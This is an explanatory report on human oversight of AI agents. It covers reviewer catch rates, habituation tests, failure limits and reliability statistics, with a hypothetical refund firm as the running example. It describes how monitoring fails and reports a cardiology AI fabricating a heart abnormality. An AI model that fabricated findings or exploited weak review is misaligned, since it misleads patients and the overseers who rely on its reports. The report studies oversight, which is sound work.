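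In the study by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers also took longer with the best display, with a median of 33 seconds per decision compared with 16 seconds for the basic prompt. For 10,000 refunds a month, that would mean about 92 hours of work instead of 45. Reviewers with the best display wrongly rejected 14% of the harmless requests, compared with 8% for the basic prompt. At the refund firm, a rate of 14% would hold up about 1,400 legitimate refunds a month.

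Dissanayake and colleagues found that programmers spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the silent defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Some of the extra time was presumably spent fixing the defect, so the figures don't show that a slower reviewer would catch twice as many defects.

Reducing the number of prompts may not be enough either. In a third group in Yan's study, an AI model handled the safest actions, leaving people with ten decisions instead of 18. They approved 46% of the overreaching actions, compared with 40% in the group that made all 18 decisions. However, the whole study took participants only about 11 minutes, which is too short to show the effect of a day of approvals.

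### Where review works well

Human review can remove most errors when the reviewer has a good independent source to check against. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, cites a drop in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% after people checked notes produced by speech recognition. A clinician who was in the room knows what the patient said, which probably helps a great deal. Omissions may still be harder to notice than false statements, because nothing on the page looks wrong.

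*A large language model for complex cardiology care* (O'Sullivan, Palepu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial using records from 107 patients with suspected genetic heart disease. General cardiologists assessed each case with or without an AI system, and specialists then graded the assessments without knowing which were assisted. They found clinically significant errors in 13.1% of the assisted assessments and 24.3% of the unassisted ones.

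The assisted cardiologists had the original test data, and they reported a probably significant fabrication by the AI in 6.5% of cases. When one of them questioned an invented heart abnormality, the system withdrew it. The trial is good evidence that doctors with AI can outperform doctors alone, but it doesn't show what share of the fabrications the cardiologists caught, because they could report only the ones they noticed.

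Doctors don't always copy what the AI suggests. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a randomised trial in real clinics, where a statistical classifier could barely distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who hadn't. This is some reassurance about automation bias outside the laboratory, but a doctor who ignores the AI isn't necessarily catching its mistakes.

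Skill in the subject seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. In the study by Dissanayake and colleagues, self-described beginners in Python fixed 17% of the silent defects and advanced programmers fixed 57%, but people who often used agents did no better than those who didn't. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, a simulation with 20 radiology residents, found much lower odds of automation bias among those with more training. Feedback may also help. After Dissanayake and colleagues showed the programmers their first-round results, the programmers fixed 51% of the silent defects, up from 28%, although practice could explain some of the improvement.

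### The ambiguity of low correction rates

Suppose the refund firm's reviewers correct two decisions in every 1,000. The agent may have made two errors and the reviewers caught both, or it may have made 20 and they caught a tenth. Both cases produce the same correction rate, which is a problem for any rule that promotes an agent when corrections become rare, as in *The Digital Apprentice*.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) shows how hard it is to separate the two explanations. The study followed 400 repeat reviewers of agent-written code changes across 11,429 reviews. The approval rate rose from 30% in the first half of each person's reviews to 37% in the second half, and the number of comments per review fell by 22% from the first tenth to the last. Approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so the reviewers weren't becoming more lenient about everything.

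Yu and colleagues think habituation fits this pattern best, mainly because the reviewers who became more approving also commented less. But better code would also produce more approvals and fewer comments, and the agents received updates during the period. Because the study has no direct measure of code quality, it can't distinguish between habituation and better code.

Correction rates also depend on who is reviewing. In *Ambient AI in primary care*, a survey of 141 British family doctors who use AI to write their notes, 41% said they correct nearly all of the notes and 16% said they correct a tenth or fewer. The doctors have different tools and patients, and probably different standards too. An agent could therefore qualify for more autonomy with one doctor but not with another for the same work.

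### When agent and reviewer fail on the same cases

The share of errors that the programmers fixed ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* also cites evidence that people defer to AI more as its output becomes harder to verify. If the cases that are hard for the agent are also hard to check, reviewers will catch a smaller share of errors in the cases where the agent makes more of them.

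Agents and reviewers may also rely on the same evidence. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers who struggle to review agent-written code sometimes treat passing tests as a guarantee that it is correct. If the agent used those tests to decide that it had finished, the developer's check adds very little.

When a firm upgrades its agent, reviewers can catch a smaller share of its errors even if they are just as careful, because more of the remaining errors are hard to spot. Suppose the old agent makes 80 easy errors and 20 hard ones a month, and reviewers catch 95% of the easy errors and 20% of the hard ones. They catch 80 of the 100. The new agent makes only ten easy errors but the same 20 hard ones, so reviewers catch 13 or 14 of the 30, or about 45%. The new agent makes 70% fewer errors, but the number that reach customers falls only from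 20 to 16 or 17. A firm that assumed reviewers would still catch 80% would expect six.

### Reading the level from behaviour

Hsu and colleagues propose that banks examine how reviewers behave before assigning a deployment to an autonomy tier. A deployment in which people approve every material action qualifies as T2 only if its approval log shows that they take time over decisions and sometimes edit or reject what the agent proposes. If the log shows reflexive acceptance, the deployment counts as T3 regardless of its software settings. In T3, the agent asks for help only when it needs it.

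The principle is right, because a T2 label would otherwise credit the bank with a safeguard it doesn't have. But even a T3 label may be too generous. A T3 agent has to recognise when it needs help, and a T2 agent that sends everything for approval may never have had to show that it can. Such a deployment would have T3 autonomy without meeting the T3 requirements. Hsu and colleagues also warn that T3 supervisors tend to become slow and disengaged, and that a well-designed T4 system with a tested safe state may be safer than a T3 system with an unreliable supervisor.

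Edits, rejections and time to approval can also be misleading signs of careful review. An excellent agent gives its reviewers little to edit or reject, so a careful reviewer's log could resemble a careless one's. Time to approval may include hours in a queue. Yu and colleagues found that the median wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours while the number of comments fell. The programmers who missed silent defects had usually done some checking, which would have looked like diligence in a log.

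Hsu and colleagues describe a more direct method, the habituation test. The bank periodically inserts proposals that are materially wrong, and the system blocks any that reviewers approve, so they never take effect. At the refund firm, a planted proposal might be a request to refund £400 for a £40 order. The share of planted errors that reviewers stop is an estimate of the catch rate.

*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) includes a similar proposal and stresses that reviewers should have their normal workload during the test. If the firm gave them a light workload and told them to expect mistakes, the test would overstate how many errors they usually catch. Planting too many errors would have a similar effect, because it would keep reviewers unusually alert.

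Hsu and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet established which patterns in approval logs indicate careful review, or whether these tests predict how reviewers respond to unusual cases. They also want protections to stop managers from using the results to punish employees. The results depend heavily on which errors are planted, since a £400 refund on a £40 order is much easier to spot than a forged receipt. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* suggests getting more realistic cases by taking past decisions, having people work out the right answers with plenty of time, and comparing those answers with what reviewers catch under normal load.

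## How can tolerable harm be turned into a failure limit for each level?

A failure limit depends on how many decisions the agent makes, what share of them people review, what share of the errors reviewers catch, and how much harm the responsible party will tolerate. The calculation is short, but it is hard to know the catch rate and to choose the tolerable harm.

### Deriving the limit

Let N be the number of decisions per period and p the agent's harmful failure rate per decision, so the agent produces N × p harmful failures. People review a share r of the decisions and catch a share c of the harmful failures they see. If they choose which decisions to review at random, they stop a share r × c of all harmful failures, which leaves:

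expected uncaught failures = N × p × (1 − r × c)

Setting this equal to the tolerable number H and solving for p gives the highest acceptable failure rate:

p_max = H ÷ (N × (1 − r × c))

The refund firm makes 10,000 decisions a month and tolerates five uncaught wrong payments. Suppose its reviewers catch 80% of the wrong payments they see, slightly more than reviewers caught in most of the experiments.

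| Arrangement | Catch rate | Highest acceptable failure rate | Wrong payments the agent may propose per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full review | 80% | 0.25% | 25 |
| 10% check before payment | 80% | About 0.054% | About 5.4 |
| No review | – | 0.05% | 5 |
| Full review, weaker reviewers | 50% | 0.1% | 10 |

Checking one refund in ten barely raises the failure limit, because nine in ten wrong payments never reach a reviewer. Even if reviewers caught every error they saw, the limit would rise only to about 0.056%. Spot checks can help a firm find out how often its agent fails, but an agent that isn't good enough to run alone will rarely be good enough to run with a 10% check.

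Mistakes about the catch rate matter much more. If the firm approves an agent with a 0.25% failure rate because it believes reviewers catch 80% of errors, but they catch only 50%, then 12 or 13 wrong payments get through each month instead of five. Overestimating the catch rate by a few points matters more when the assumed rate is high. At an assumed catch rate of 95%, the limit would be 1%, but if the true rate were 90%, the harm would be double what the firm expected. A firm that is unsure of its catch rate should therefore use a low estimate.

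The formula also limits a monthly average, so an agent exactly at the limit would exceed five uncaught wrong payments in about 38% of months by chance, even if its errors were independent. If managers want to stay within five in 95% of months, the average has to be about 2.6, which roughly halves every limit in the table.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) uses a similar formula, which multiplies the probability of failure by the probability that a failure leads to harm and by the average severity of that harm. In the paper's invented example, a lender's system processes 1,000 applications a month, fails on 3% of them, and loses $50,000 each time a failure does harm. The lender can expect 25.5 harmful decisions a month if 85% of failures go through, or 4.5 if reviewers catch 85% of them.

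They calculate a loss from a failure rate, but the calculation can also be reversed. A lender that tolerated two harmful decisions a month would need a failure rate of about 1.3% or less with those reviewers. The example also shows that r is easy to forget, because the reviewers see only approvals above $10,000, yet the calculation assumes they catch 85% of all failures.

Some harm involves no failure. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026), a later method for deciding whether to authorise an AI system, separates harm caused by failures from harm caused by misuse and harm caused by systems that work as intended. If the refund policy is unfair, an agent that applies it perfectly will still harm customers, however low the limit on p.

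### Why no single number fits a level

The limit falls as volume rises. If the refund firm grows to 20,000 decisions a month and still tolerates five wrong payments, the limit drops to 0.125% with full review and 0.025% without. A small shop that makes 200 refund decisions a month and also tolerates five wrong payments could leave an agent unsupervised at a failure rate of 2.5%. All of these deployments could have the same autonomy level, so a framework that set one threshold for the level would be wrong for most of them. The framework could instead include the formula, and each firm could enter its own figures.

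*Evaluation Blindness* (2026), a paper about AI failures that monitoring misses, instead proposes fixed "failure budgets". They allow one weighted failure per 1,000 requests for decisions such as credit and medical triage, five for customer-facing systems, 20 for internal tools and 100 for experiments. The paper rightly calls the choice of budget "a business and legal decision, not a technical one". But it doesn't derive these limits from any amount of harm, and the permitted rates stay the same however many requests a system handles. A customer-service agent could have 50 medium-severity failures in 10,000 requests, or 2,500 in 500,000, and stay within its budget.

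### A limit for each severity

The failure budgets count a critical failure as three, a high-severity one as two, a medium one as one and a low one as a half. At 100,000 credit decisions a month, the budget would be 100 of these weighted failures, enough to allow 33 critical ones. One critical and one high-severity failure would use 5% of that, but the table in the paper's example gives 50% and a warning, which makes the budget look stricter than it is.

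Any weighting like this lets a firm accept a few disasters in exchange for avoiding many trivial errors. Setting a separate limit for each class of harm, with its own H and catch rate, is safer. Suppose the refund firm adds a rule that no more than one uncaught wrong payment a year may exceed £1,000. With full review and an 80% catch rate, the agent may propose at most one such payment in 24,000 decisions. Without review, the limit is one in 120,000. The firm would also have to measure what share of these large errors its reviewers catch, since catch rates vary a lot between kinds of error.

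Rates this low are hard to demonstrate, so a hard cap in the payment system may be better than a failure limit. In *Maximizing LLM Utility While Managing LLM Fallibility*, a review of how systems can cope with unreliable language models, Samani and Atkeson (2026) recommend an independently verified mechanism for errors that matter even when they are rare. Such a mechanism works no matter how often the model makes the error. Srivastava also wants limits on an agent's authority to be enforced outside the model, and doesn't let business benefits offset a prohibited outcome.

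Some harms, such as distress or loss of reputation, have no natural unit. For these, Srivastava suggests estimating the probability that harm reaches at least a stated level, rather than giving each level a number and averaging. A firm could then tolerate, say, one complaint a year serious enough to go to a regulator.

### Large losses and linked errors

A limit on average harm still allows rare, very large losses. One refund agent might make five wrong payments of £40 every month. Another might make none except once in 1,000 months, when it gets stuck in a loop and makes 5,000 wrong payments of £40. Both average five wrong payments and £200 a month, so both meet the same limit, but only the second could bankrupt a small firm.

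Something like this happened to the trading firm Knight Capital in 2012, when faulty software lost $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah fit the loss to their formula and infer a 98% probability of failure per deployment. This seems to be a mistake, because it treats a loss that happened once as the average loss, and a single disaster is very little evidence of how often disasters happen.

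Srivastava also recommends looking at "stressed loss", the loss in a severe but plausible scenario, which can be estimated without knowing how likely the scenario is. The refund firm could estimate how much its agent might pay out over a weekend before anyone noticed. If the answer is more than the firm could survive, it needs a cap on total daily payments, whatever the agent's average failure rate.

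Linked errors also affect how much a firm can rely on a second safeguard. Suppose reviewers miss 20% of wrong payments and an automatic fraud check misses 10%. If their misses are independent, 2% get past both, and the agent's limit is 2.5%. But if the fraud check misses only payments that the reviewers also miss, 10% get past both, and the limit is 0.5%. Without evidence that the misses are independent, the firm should use 0.5%. Language models can share mistakes too. Samani and Atkeson cite a chemistry study in which every model tested underestimated the same quantity, so changing the weight given to each model couldn't remove the error.

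Agents can also pass errors to each other. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated a financial institution with 17 agents. When the agent that executes trades failed its test, the paper's rule blocked the six agents that depended on it, directly or indirectly. The simulation shows how far one failure can reach but doesn't measure how often that happens. Still, an institution with a chain like this has to divide the tolerable harm, H, between its agents instead of allowing each one the full amount, much as aviation regulators divided their accident allowance between failure conditions. The paper's risk score for each agent can't guide this division, because it combines impact, autonomy and tools using weights that Narayanan and Nagaraj chose, and includes no failure rate.

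### Acting alone only when confident

Reviewers doing random checks spend most of their time on refunds that were correct anyway. Under selective autonomy, the agent acts alone when it is confident and passes other cases to a person. The formula then uses q, the share of harmful failures that are among the reviewed cases, in place of r. If the refund agent sends its 1,000 least certain decisions to reviewers, and these include 60% of its wrong payments, the limit becomes 5 ÷ (10,000 × (1 − 0.6 × 0.8)), or about 0.096%. That is nearly double the limit for a random 10% check, with the same number of reviews.

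This works only if the agent is less confident when it is wrong, which many agents are not. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, provide a way to test it. In their method, READY, an agent completes a set of cases and states its confidence in each. The evaluator picks a confidence cut-off, above which the firm accepts the agent's answer and below which a person takes the case. The reliability of the whole arrangement is:

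reliability = (share accepted × success rate on accepted cases) + (share reviewed × success rate of review)

The evaluator uses half the cases to find the cheapest cut-off that exceeds the target reliability by a margin, then tests it unchanged on the other half. The cut-off passes only if the lower confidence bound on reliability in the second half still meets the target.

Chatrath and colleagues tried this on 16 AI systems and 750 clinical audit cases, or 12,000 runs. In one type of case, the system had to work out from hospital records whether an intensive-care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, GPT-5.4 needed people to review 39.2% of cases and Sonnet 5 only 29.6%, because Sonnet 5's confidence was a better guide to its errors. Across the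 16 systems, accuracy was almost unrelated to how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones.

Two systems show how the method can fail. GLM-5.2 needed review of only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower end of the estimate was 72.5%, so it didn't pass. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported only five different confidence values, and the only cut-off that passed sent every case to a person, which left the system with no autonomy.

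Chatrath and colleagues assumed that people would get 90% of the reviewed cases right, but no clinician reviewed any cases in this test. The systems' accepted answers were less than 90% accurate at every cut-off, so no arrangement could exceed 90% accuracy, however few cases the agent handled alone. Lowering the assumption to 80% raised the average share of cases needing review, across a range of targets, from 53% to 76%. The highest target that any system could then meet while still handling some cases alone was 77.5%.

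The 90% figure may be optimistic, because the reviewed cases are the ones that are hard for the agent. If the agent is right on 55% of them, reviewers have to correct about 78% of its errors, and leave all its correct answers unchanged, to reach 90%. A clinician who does the audit from scratch might manage this, but one who only glances at the agent's answer probably wouldn't.

With a stricter definition of success, which also required the agent to reach its answer without a serious process error, Chatrath and colleagues found that the average share of cases needing review rose to about 70%. A 76% target is also far below the 99.95% that the refund firm needs without review, and the best systems in the test reached only 75.7% alone. Chatrath and colleagues allow for an extra limit on the average loss in the worst cases, but the worst 1% of their 375 test cases is fewer than four cases.

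Cases can also be selected for review using criteria other than confidence. Chatrath and colleagues found that a rule that sent every "indeterminate" answer for review needed slightly less review on average than selecting by confidence alone, although they had expected it to waste reviewers' time. The refund firm could send all large or unusual claims to a person, however confident the agent is.

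### Choosing the tolerable harm

Data can supply N, p, r and c, but H and any severity weights are value judgements. Who bears the harm also matters. The refund firm loses money when its agent overpays, but customers lose money when the agent wrongly refuses a refund. If the firm limits only wrong payments, an agent could meet the limit by refusing every request. Wrong refusals therefore need their own limit, and customers or a regulator should help set it, because the firm has little reason to make it strict.

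There are at least three ways to choose how much harm to accept. One is a fixed limit, such as five wrong payments a month. It is easy to understand and keeps total harm from growing with volume, but it doesn't account for the value of the agent's work or the cost of review.

Another option is a cost-benefit rule. Srivastava and Sah choose the degree of automation that minimises the combined cost of automation, oversight and expected losses. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) similarly adds a penalty for each unsupervised error to the cost of the agent's work and of passing decisions to people. Setting that penalty requires a value judgement. Suppose a review costs the refund firm 50p and a wrong payment costs it £50. With an 80% catch rate, review pays for itself only if more than 1.25% of the agent's decisions are wrong payments. An agent with a 1% failure rate would therefore run unreviewed and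 make 100 wrong payments a month. The rule is reasonable when the firm bears all the losses and can easily afford them. It works badly when the losses fall on other people, because the firm may leave them out of the calculation.

A third option is to require the agent to do no worse than a competent person, much as regulators required new aircraft to do no worse than existing ones. If the firm's staff used to make 12 uncaught wrong payments in 10,000 decisions, the agent would be allowed the same rate. This rule is easy to defend to customers, but it can preserve a poor record, and it allows all the errors to happen on the same day. It also permits more total harm if a cheap agent leads the firm to take on more work.

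| Rule | Highest wrong-payment rate without review | If volume doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed limit of five a month | 0.05% | The limit halves |
| Cost-benefit, at 50p per review and £50 per wrong payment | 1.25% | No change |
| No worse than staff who make 12 in 10,000 | 0.12% | No change |

The three rules differ by a factor of 25 for the same agent and firm, so the choice between them can matter more than a precise measurement of p. They also work better in combination. The staff's record is a good starting point for H, with stricter limits for severe harms and for harms to people who had no say. The firm can then use cost to choose among the arrangements that meet the limit, as READY does.

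This order can lead to reviews that cost more than the losses they prevent. An agent with a 0.2% failure rate would need people to review about 94% of refunds to stay within five wrong payments a month. That would cost the firm about £4,700 a month and prevent about £750 of losses. Managers who think this is absurd should raise H and explain why, rather than keep the limit and let the reviews lapse.

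## How many trials does it take to show that an agent meets a limit?

A firm needs about 3 ÷ p trials with no failures to show, at the usual 95% confidence level, that an agent's failure rate is below a limit p. The refund firm's limits, which follow from the harm it tolerates, require 1,197 failure-free trials under full review (a limit of 0.25%) or 5,990 without review (0.05%). Both are practical, but testing alone soon becomes impractical for much rarer failures, and the methods that need fewer trials rely on assumptions that the trials don't test.

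### Observed rates and upper bounds

Suppose the firm tests its agent on 1,000 refunds and finds two wrong payments. The observed rate is 0.2%, under the 0.25% limit, but that may be luck. An agent with a true rate of 0.6% would make two or fewer wrong payments in 1,000 refunds about 6% of the time. The firm should instead compare the limit with an upper confidence bound, the true rate at which two or fewer wrong payments would occur only 5% of the time. Here the bound is about 0.63%, so the test doesn't show that the agent meets the limit.

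The calculation is simplest when there are no failures. If each trial fails independently with probability p, the chance that all n trials succeed is (1 − p)^n. The firm wants an agent exactly at the limit to pass no more than 5% of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so n = ln(0.05) ÷ ln(1 − p)

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, and ln(0.05) is close to −3, so n is about 3 ÷ p. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Conversely, after n trials without a failure, the upper bound is about 3 ÷ n.

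The 95% means that an agent whose failure rate is exactly at the limit has a one in 20 chance of passing the test. It doesn't mean that 95% of the agents that pass meet the limit. If most of the agents a firm tests are over the limit, a large share of those that pass may be over it too.

Many published safety tests are too small to rule out rare failures. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) examines eight sets of prompts that testers use to elicit harmful answers. A model that gave a harmful answer to one prompt in 1,000 would have a 73% chance of giving none on StrongREJECT, a set of 313 prompts. Even if a model gave no harmful answers on the largest set, which has 2,100 prompts, the upper bound on its failure rate would still be 0.14%.

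Requiring a run with no failures can also reject a good agent. An agent whose true failure rate is half the 0.05% limit has only a 22% chance of getting through 5,990 trials without a failure. The firm can allow one failure if it runs more trials, about 1,900 for the 0.25% limit and 9,490 for the 0.05% limit. For an agent with a tenth of the permitted failure rate, this raises the chance of passing from 74% to 92%. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a method for evaluating AI systems trained by trial and error, requires 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three.

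The firm has to choose the number of permitted failures in advance. If it plans 5,990 trials but extends the test to 9,490 whenever it sees one failure, an agent exactly at the limit will pass about 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. The firm also needs more trials if its graders miss failures. If they miss a fifth of the wrong payments, it needs about 7,490 trials with no detected failures instead of 5,990.

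### Repeated runs of the same tasks

Running the agent once on each of 6,000 different refund claims is a better test than running it 100 times on each of 60. Suppose the agent always fails on one claim in 100 and never on the rest, so its failure rate is 1%, twenty times the limit for working without review. If the 60 claims are chosen at random, there is a 55% chance that they include none the agent gets wrong (0.99^60), and then all 6,000 runs succeed. With 6,000 different claims, the chance of missing the problem is practically zero.

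Statisticians correct for this clustering by dividing the number of runs by the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The design effect is 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per task and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same task. With 100 runs per task and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 10.9, so 6,000 runs are equivalent to about 550 independent trials. If runs of the same task always end the same way, the 6,000 runs are equivalent to 60 trials, one per task. A test with no failures cannot provide an estimate of ρ, so the cautious choice is to count tasks instead of runs.

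Developers' reports can obscure the difference between counting runs and counting tasks. According to *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026), one OpenAI result came from repeated runs of a single task, while an Anthropic result counted tasks, each attempted 30 times. A reported 0% may also be rounded, and calculating a bound from it requires the number of trials.

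Repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, through pass^k (success on all of k attempts). If an agent succeeds on c of n runs, the estimate is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure:

pass^k = C(c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. With nine successes in ten runs and k = 5, the estimate is C(9, 5) ÷ C(10, 5) = 126 ÷ 252, or 50%. The tester then averages the estimates across tasks. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) recommend this kind of measure in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*. They would count an attempt as a success only if it also leaves stored data correct and causes no side effects.

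Consistency matters to the refund firm because a dishonest customer can send the same claim again. An agent that pays a particular false claim 1% of the time has nearly a 10% chance of paying it at least once in ten attempts. But a high pass^k on 60 claims provides no evidence about kinds of claim the test left out.

### Failures too rare to test for

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. A tester would wait about 1.1 million years on average to see a failure with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies.

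Littlewood and Strigini (1993) reached a similar conclusion in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They argue that when a system has run for some time without failing, an observer with no prior opinion should give it an even chance of running for the same time again before its first failure. By the same reasoning, a refund agent that has handled 6,000 cases without a wrong payment has about an even chance of making one in the next 6,000.

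The best-known estimate for self-driving cars comes from Kalra and Paddock (2016), in *Driving to Safety*. They used the American rates for human drivers as benchmarks, with 95% confidence throughout:

| Event | Human rate per 100 million miles | Failure-free miles to show a rate no higher | Miles to show a rate 20% lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death | 1.09 | 275 million | 11 billion |
| Reported injury | 77 | 3.9 million | 161 million |
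| Reported crash | 190 | 1.6 million | 65 million |

A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles, and about 500 years to cover 11 billion. The figures in the last column are so much larger because they are for an 80% chance of detecting a fairly small difference between two rates. By Kalra and Paddock's formula, the refund firm would need about 103,000 trials to show that its agent was 20% better than staff who make 12 wrong payments in 10,000 decisions, compared with 2,495 trials without a wrong payment to show a rate below the staff's.

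Most office agents are easier to test than aircraft or cars. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system received only one input a day, and each test took a tenth of a second, the required testing time would fall from 1.1 million years to 1.3 years. A refund agent makes more than one decision a day, but its developer can run thousands of test cases at once. The main obstacle is then the time it takes to check whether each answer was right, which Butler and Finelli also warned about.

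### Ways to need fewer trials

#### Prior evidence

Bayesian methods combine the trial results with what the firm already had reason to believe. Suppose the firm is 80% sure that its agent's failure rate is a tenth of the 0.05% limit, and thinks that otherwise the rate is just above the limit. About 3,460 failure-free trials would make the firm 95% sure that the agent meets the limit. If the earlier evidence justified only 50% confidence, the same trials would raise that confidence to about 83%.

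*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies a conservative version of this method to the driving example. With the prior beliefs it assumes, 69 million miles without a death are enough, instead of 275 million. But if 43 deaths occurred, the method would require 10 to 20 times as many miles as the alternatives. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) drops the assumption that tests are independent. Under its approach, consecutive failures require more further testing than scattered ones.

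The saving therefore depends on having good grounds for the prior belief, and a developer's track record provides only modest ones. By Littlewood and Strigini's formula, if all of a developer's last n products met their targets, an observer with no other information should assign a probability of (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2) to the next one meeting its target. Eight agents in a row that met their targets would justify a probability of 90% for the ninth, and only if it is similar to the others. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) likewise concludes that every new version of a car's software needs some road testing, because reliability doesn't always improve from one version to the next.

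#### Stress testing with reweighting

A firm can concentrate its trials on difficult cases and then weight the results by how common those cases are in the agent's actual work. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) takes this approach furthest by proving that a program is correct on most inputs and sampling only the rest. Without such proofs, it would take about three billion runs to show that a program meets a limit of one failure in a billion.

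Suppose the refund firm's payment system makes a wrong payment impossible on the 95% of claims that are routine. The agent can then fail on up to 1% of the other claims and still meet the overall limit of 0.05%, so 299 clean trials on those claims are enough. This assumes that the firm knows the proportions and that the routine claims are safe. If 10% of claims were outside the safe group, the same test would allow an overall failure rate of up to 0.1%. If the firm only believes that the routine claims are safe, it still needs about 5,700 clean trials on them, so concentrating on the other claims doesn't reduce the total number of trials.

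Choosing the difficult cases is also harder for software than for a bridge, which engineers can load until it bends. Littlewood and Strigini point out that software fails because of specific, non-obvious combinations of events, not too much of some identifiable stress. Stress tests are therefore good for finding faults, but they yield a failure rate only if the tester can estimate how often such combinations occur.

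#### Near-misses

Bishop's (2016) reply to the driving study, *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take to Demonstrate Autonomous Vehicle Reliability?*, suggested counting crashes instead of deaths. He thought a million miles would then be enough, or 10,000 miles for each of 100 cars. Seat belts and airbags will still keep most crashes from being fatal, but the argument assumes that driverless cars' crashes are no deadlier than human drivers'.

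The refund firm could do something similar for wrong payments above £1,000, which must occur in fewer than one in 120,000 decisions for the agent to work without review. Testing this limit directly would take about 359,000 trials with no such payment. If one wrong payment in 50 is that large, the firm can instead require fewer than one wrong payment of any size in 2,400 decisions, which would take about 7,200 trials with no wrong payments. However, the figure of one in 50 would probably come from the staff's old records and may not hold for the agent, which might make fewer but larger errors if it sometimes misreads a decimal point.

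Near-misses also tend to cluster. Pan and colleagues analysed 479 occasions when test cars from four companies left self-driving mode. For two of the companies, the monthly counts varied two to three times as much as expected by chance. After allowing for this, they could no longer distinguish Waymo's apparent improvement from no change.

#### Sequential tests

A sequential test lets the firm check the results as they arrive and stop once they are clear enough. The classic version, Wald's sequential probability ratio test, compares how likely the results would be from an acceptable agent and from an unacceptable one. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) estimates that this test needs about 58 sessions to distinguish an agent that succeeds 95% of the time from one that succeeds 85% of the time, compared with 184 for a fixed-size test. This overstates the saving,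 because the 184 comes from a very general formula and a standard fixed-size test would need roughly 100. The average saving also shrinks when the agent's true rate is close to the limit.

Sequential testing saves trials by rejecting bad agents early, and on average it needs fewer trials than a fixed test that permits several failures. It can't reduce the number of trials needed when an agent never fails, because an agent exactly at the 0.05% limit has more than a 5% chance of passing any test that accepts agents after fewer than 5,990 trials without a failure.

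Ordinary sequential tests also require the firm to fix its stopping rule in advance. Bhardwaj and colleagues describe a version that stays valid even if managers watch the results and stop whenever they like. It works like a series of bets against the claim that the agent is too unreliable, and the agent passes once the winnings reach 20 times the original stake. In simulations, agents exactly at the limit passed at most 4.7% of the time. The trials don't have to be independent, but the result applies to later work only if the agent and its cases stay the same. When the researchers fed the system 340 consecutive failures after the agent had passed, the pass stayed in force, as they intended, so a firm would need a separate rule for withdrawing it.

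### Systems with several steps or agents

When a job passes through several agents, developers often multiply the agents' success rates. Two stages that each succeed on 99% of tasks would then both succeed on about 98%. Like the same calculation for aircraft parts, this assumes that failures are independent. If the stages tend to fail on the same tasks, the chain succeeds more often than the multiplied rate. Such overlap is a danger only when one agent backs up or checks another.

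Bhardwaj and colleagues measured this overlap by giving 6,000 retail and financial tasks to two copies of the same Mistral model. The first copy failed on 39.4% of tasks and the second on 37.2%. Both failed on 36.3%, so when either copy failed, the other usually did too. If the failures had been independent, both would have failed on 14.6% of tasks.

The second copy worked from the first one's output, so some of its errors may have come from the first. However, failures were also strongly correlated when the agents never saw each other's work. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the correlation, but choosing one from a different vendor made no consistent further difference. These agents failed on more than a third of their tasks, so the exact overlap may be different for agents that rarely fail.

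Testing agents separately can't show that they almost never fail together. Butler and Finelli showed that, to establish this for two programs, a tester has to watch for joint failures directly, which takes as long as testing the whole system. They also describe an experiment by Knight and Leveson in which 27 separately written versions of a program failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

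Bhardwaj and colleagues propose three tiers of certificate for systems with several agents, depending on the evidence:

- Tier 0: the tester has run the whole system on every task and counts its failures directly.
- Tier 1: the tester has records of which stages succeeded together, and calculates the lowest overall success rate consistent with them.
- Tier 2: the tester fits a statistical model of how the failures are related.

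Tier 2 serves only as a diagnostic, because a wrong model can give false assurance. In one simulation, the model fitted the data on single stages and pairs of stages but was wrong about how often all three stages succeeded. Its 95% lower bound was correct in 36% of runs with 250 tasks and in only 1% with 2,000, because more data narrowed the estimate around the wrong value.

Tier 1 is safe but can be very cautious. In a test of four agents on 717 tasks, all four succeeded 53.3% of the time. The Tier 1 lower bound was 24.6% using pairs of agents and 41.2% using groups of three as well. Counting the whole system's successes directly would have given a bound of about 50%. A firm that can test its whole system, including the human reviewers, should do so. Even then, the certificate covers only the mix of tasks, model versions and arrangement of agents in the test.

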